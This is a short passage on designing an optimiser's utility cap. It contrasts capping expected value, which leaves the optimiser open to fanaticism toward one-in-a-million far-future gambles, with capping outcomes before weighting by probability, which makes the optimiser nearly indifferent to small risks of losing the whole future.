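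For gambles, the designer must choose whether to apply the cap before or after multiplying by the probability. A one-in-a-million chance of a trillion far-future units has an expected value of a million. If a hard cap of 20 applies to that expected value, the gamble adds the full 20, and the optimiser may give up almost 20 units now for a payoff that will almost certainly never happen. If the cap applies to the outcome before multiplying, the gamble adds only 0.00002. That prevents fanaticism, but it also makes the optimiser nearly indifferent to a one-in-a-million chance of losing the whole future.
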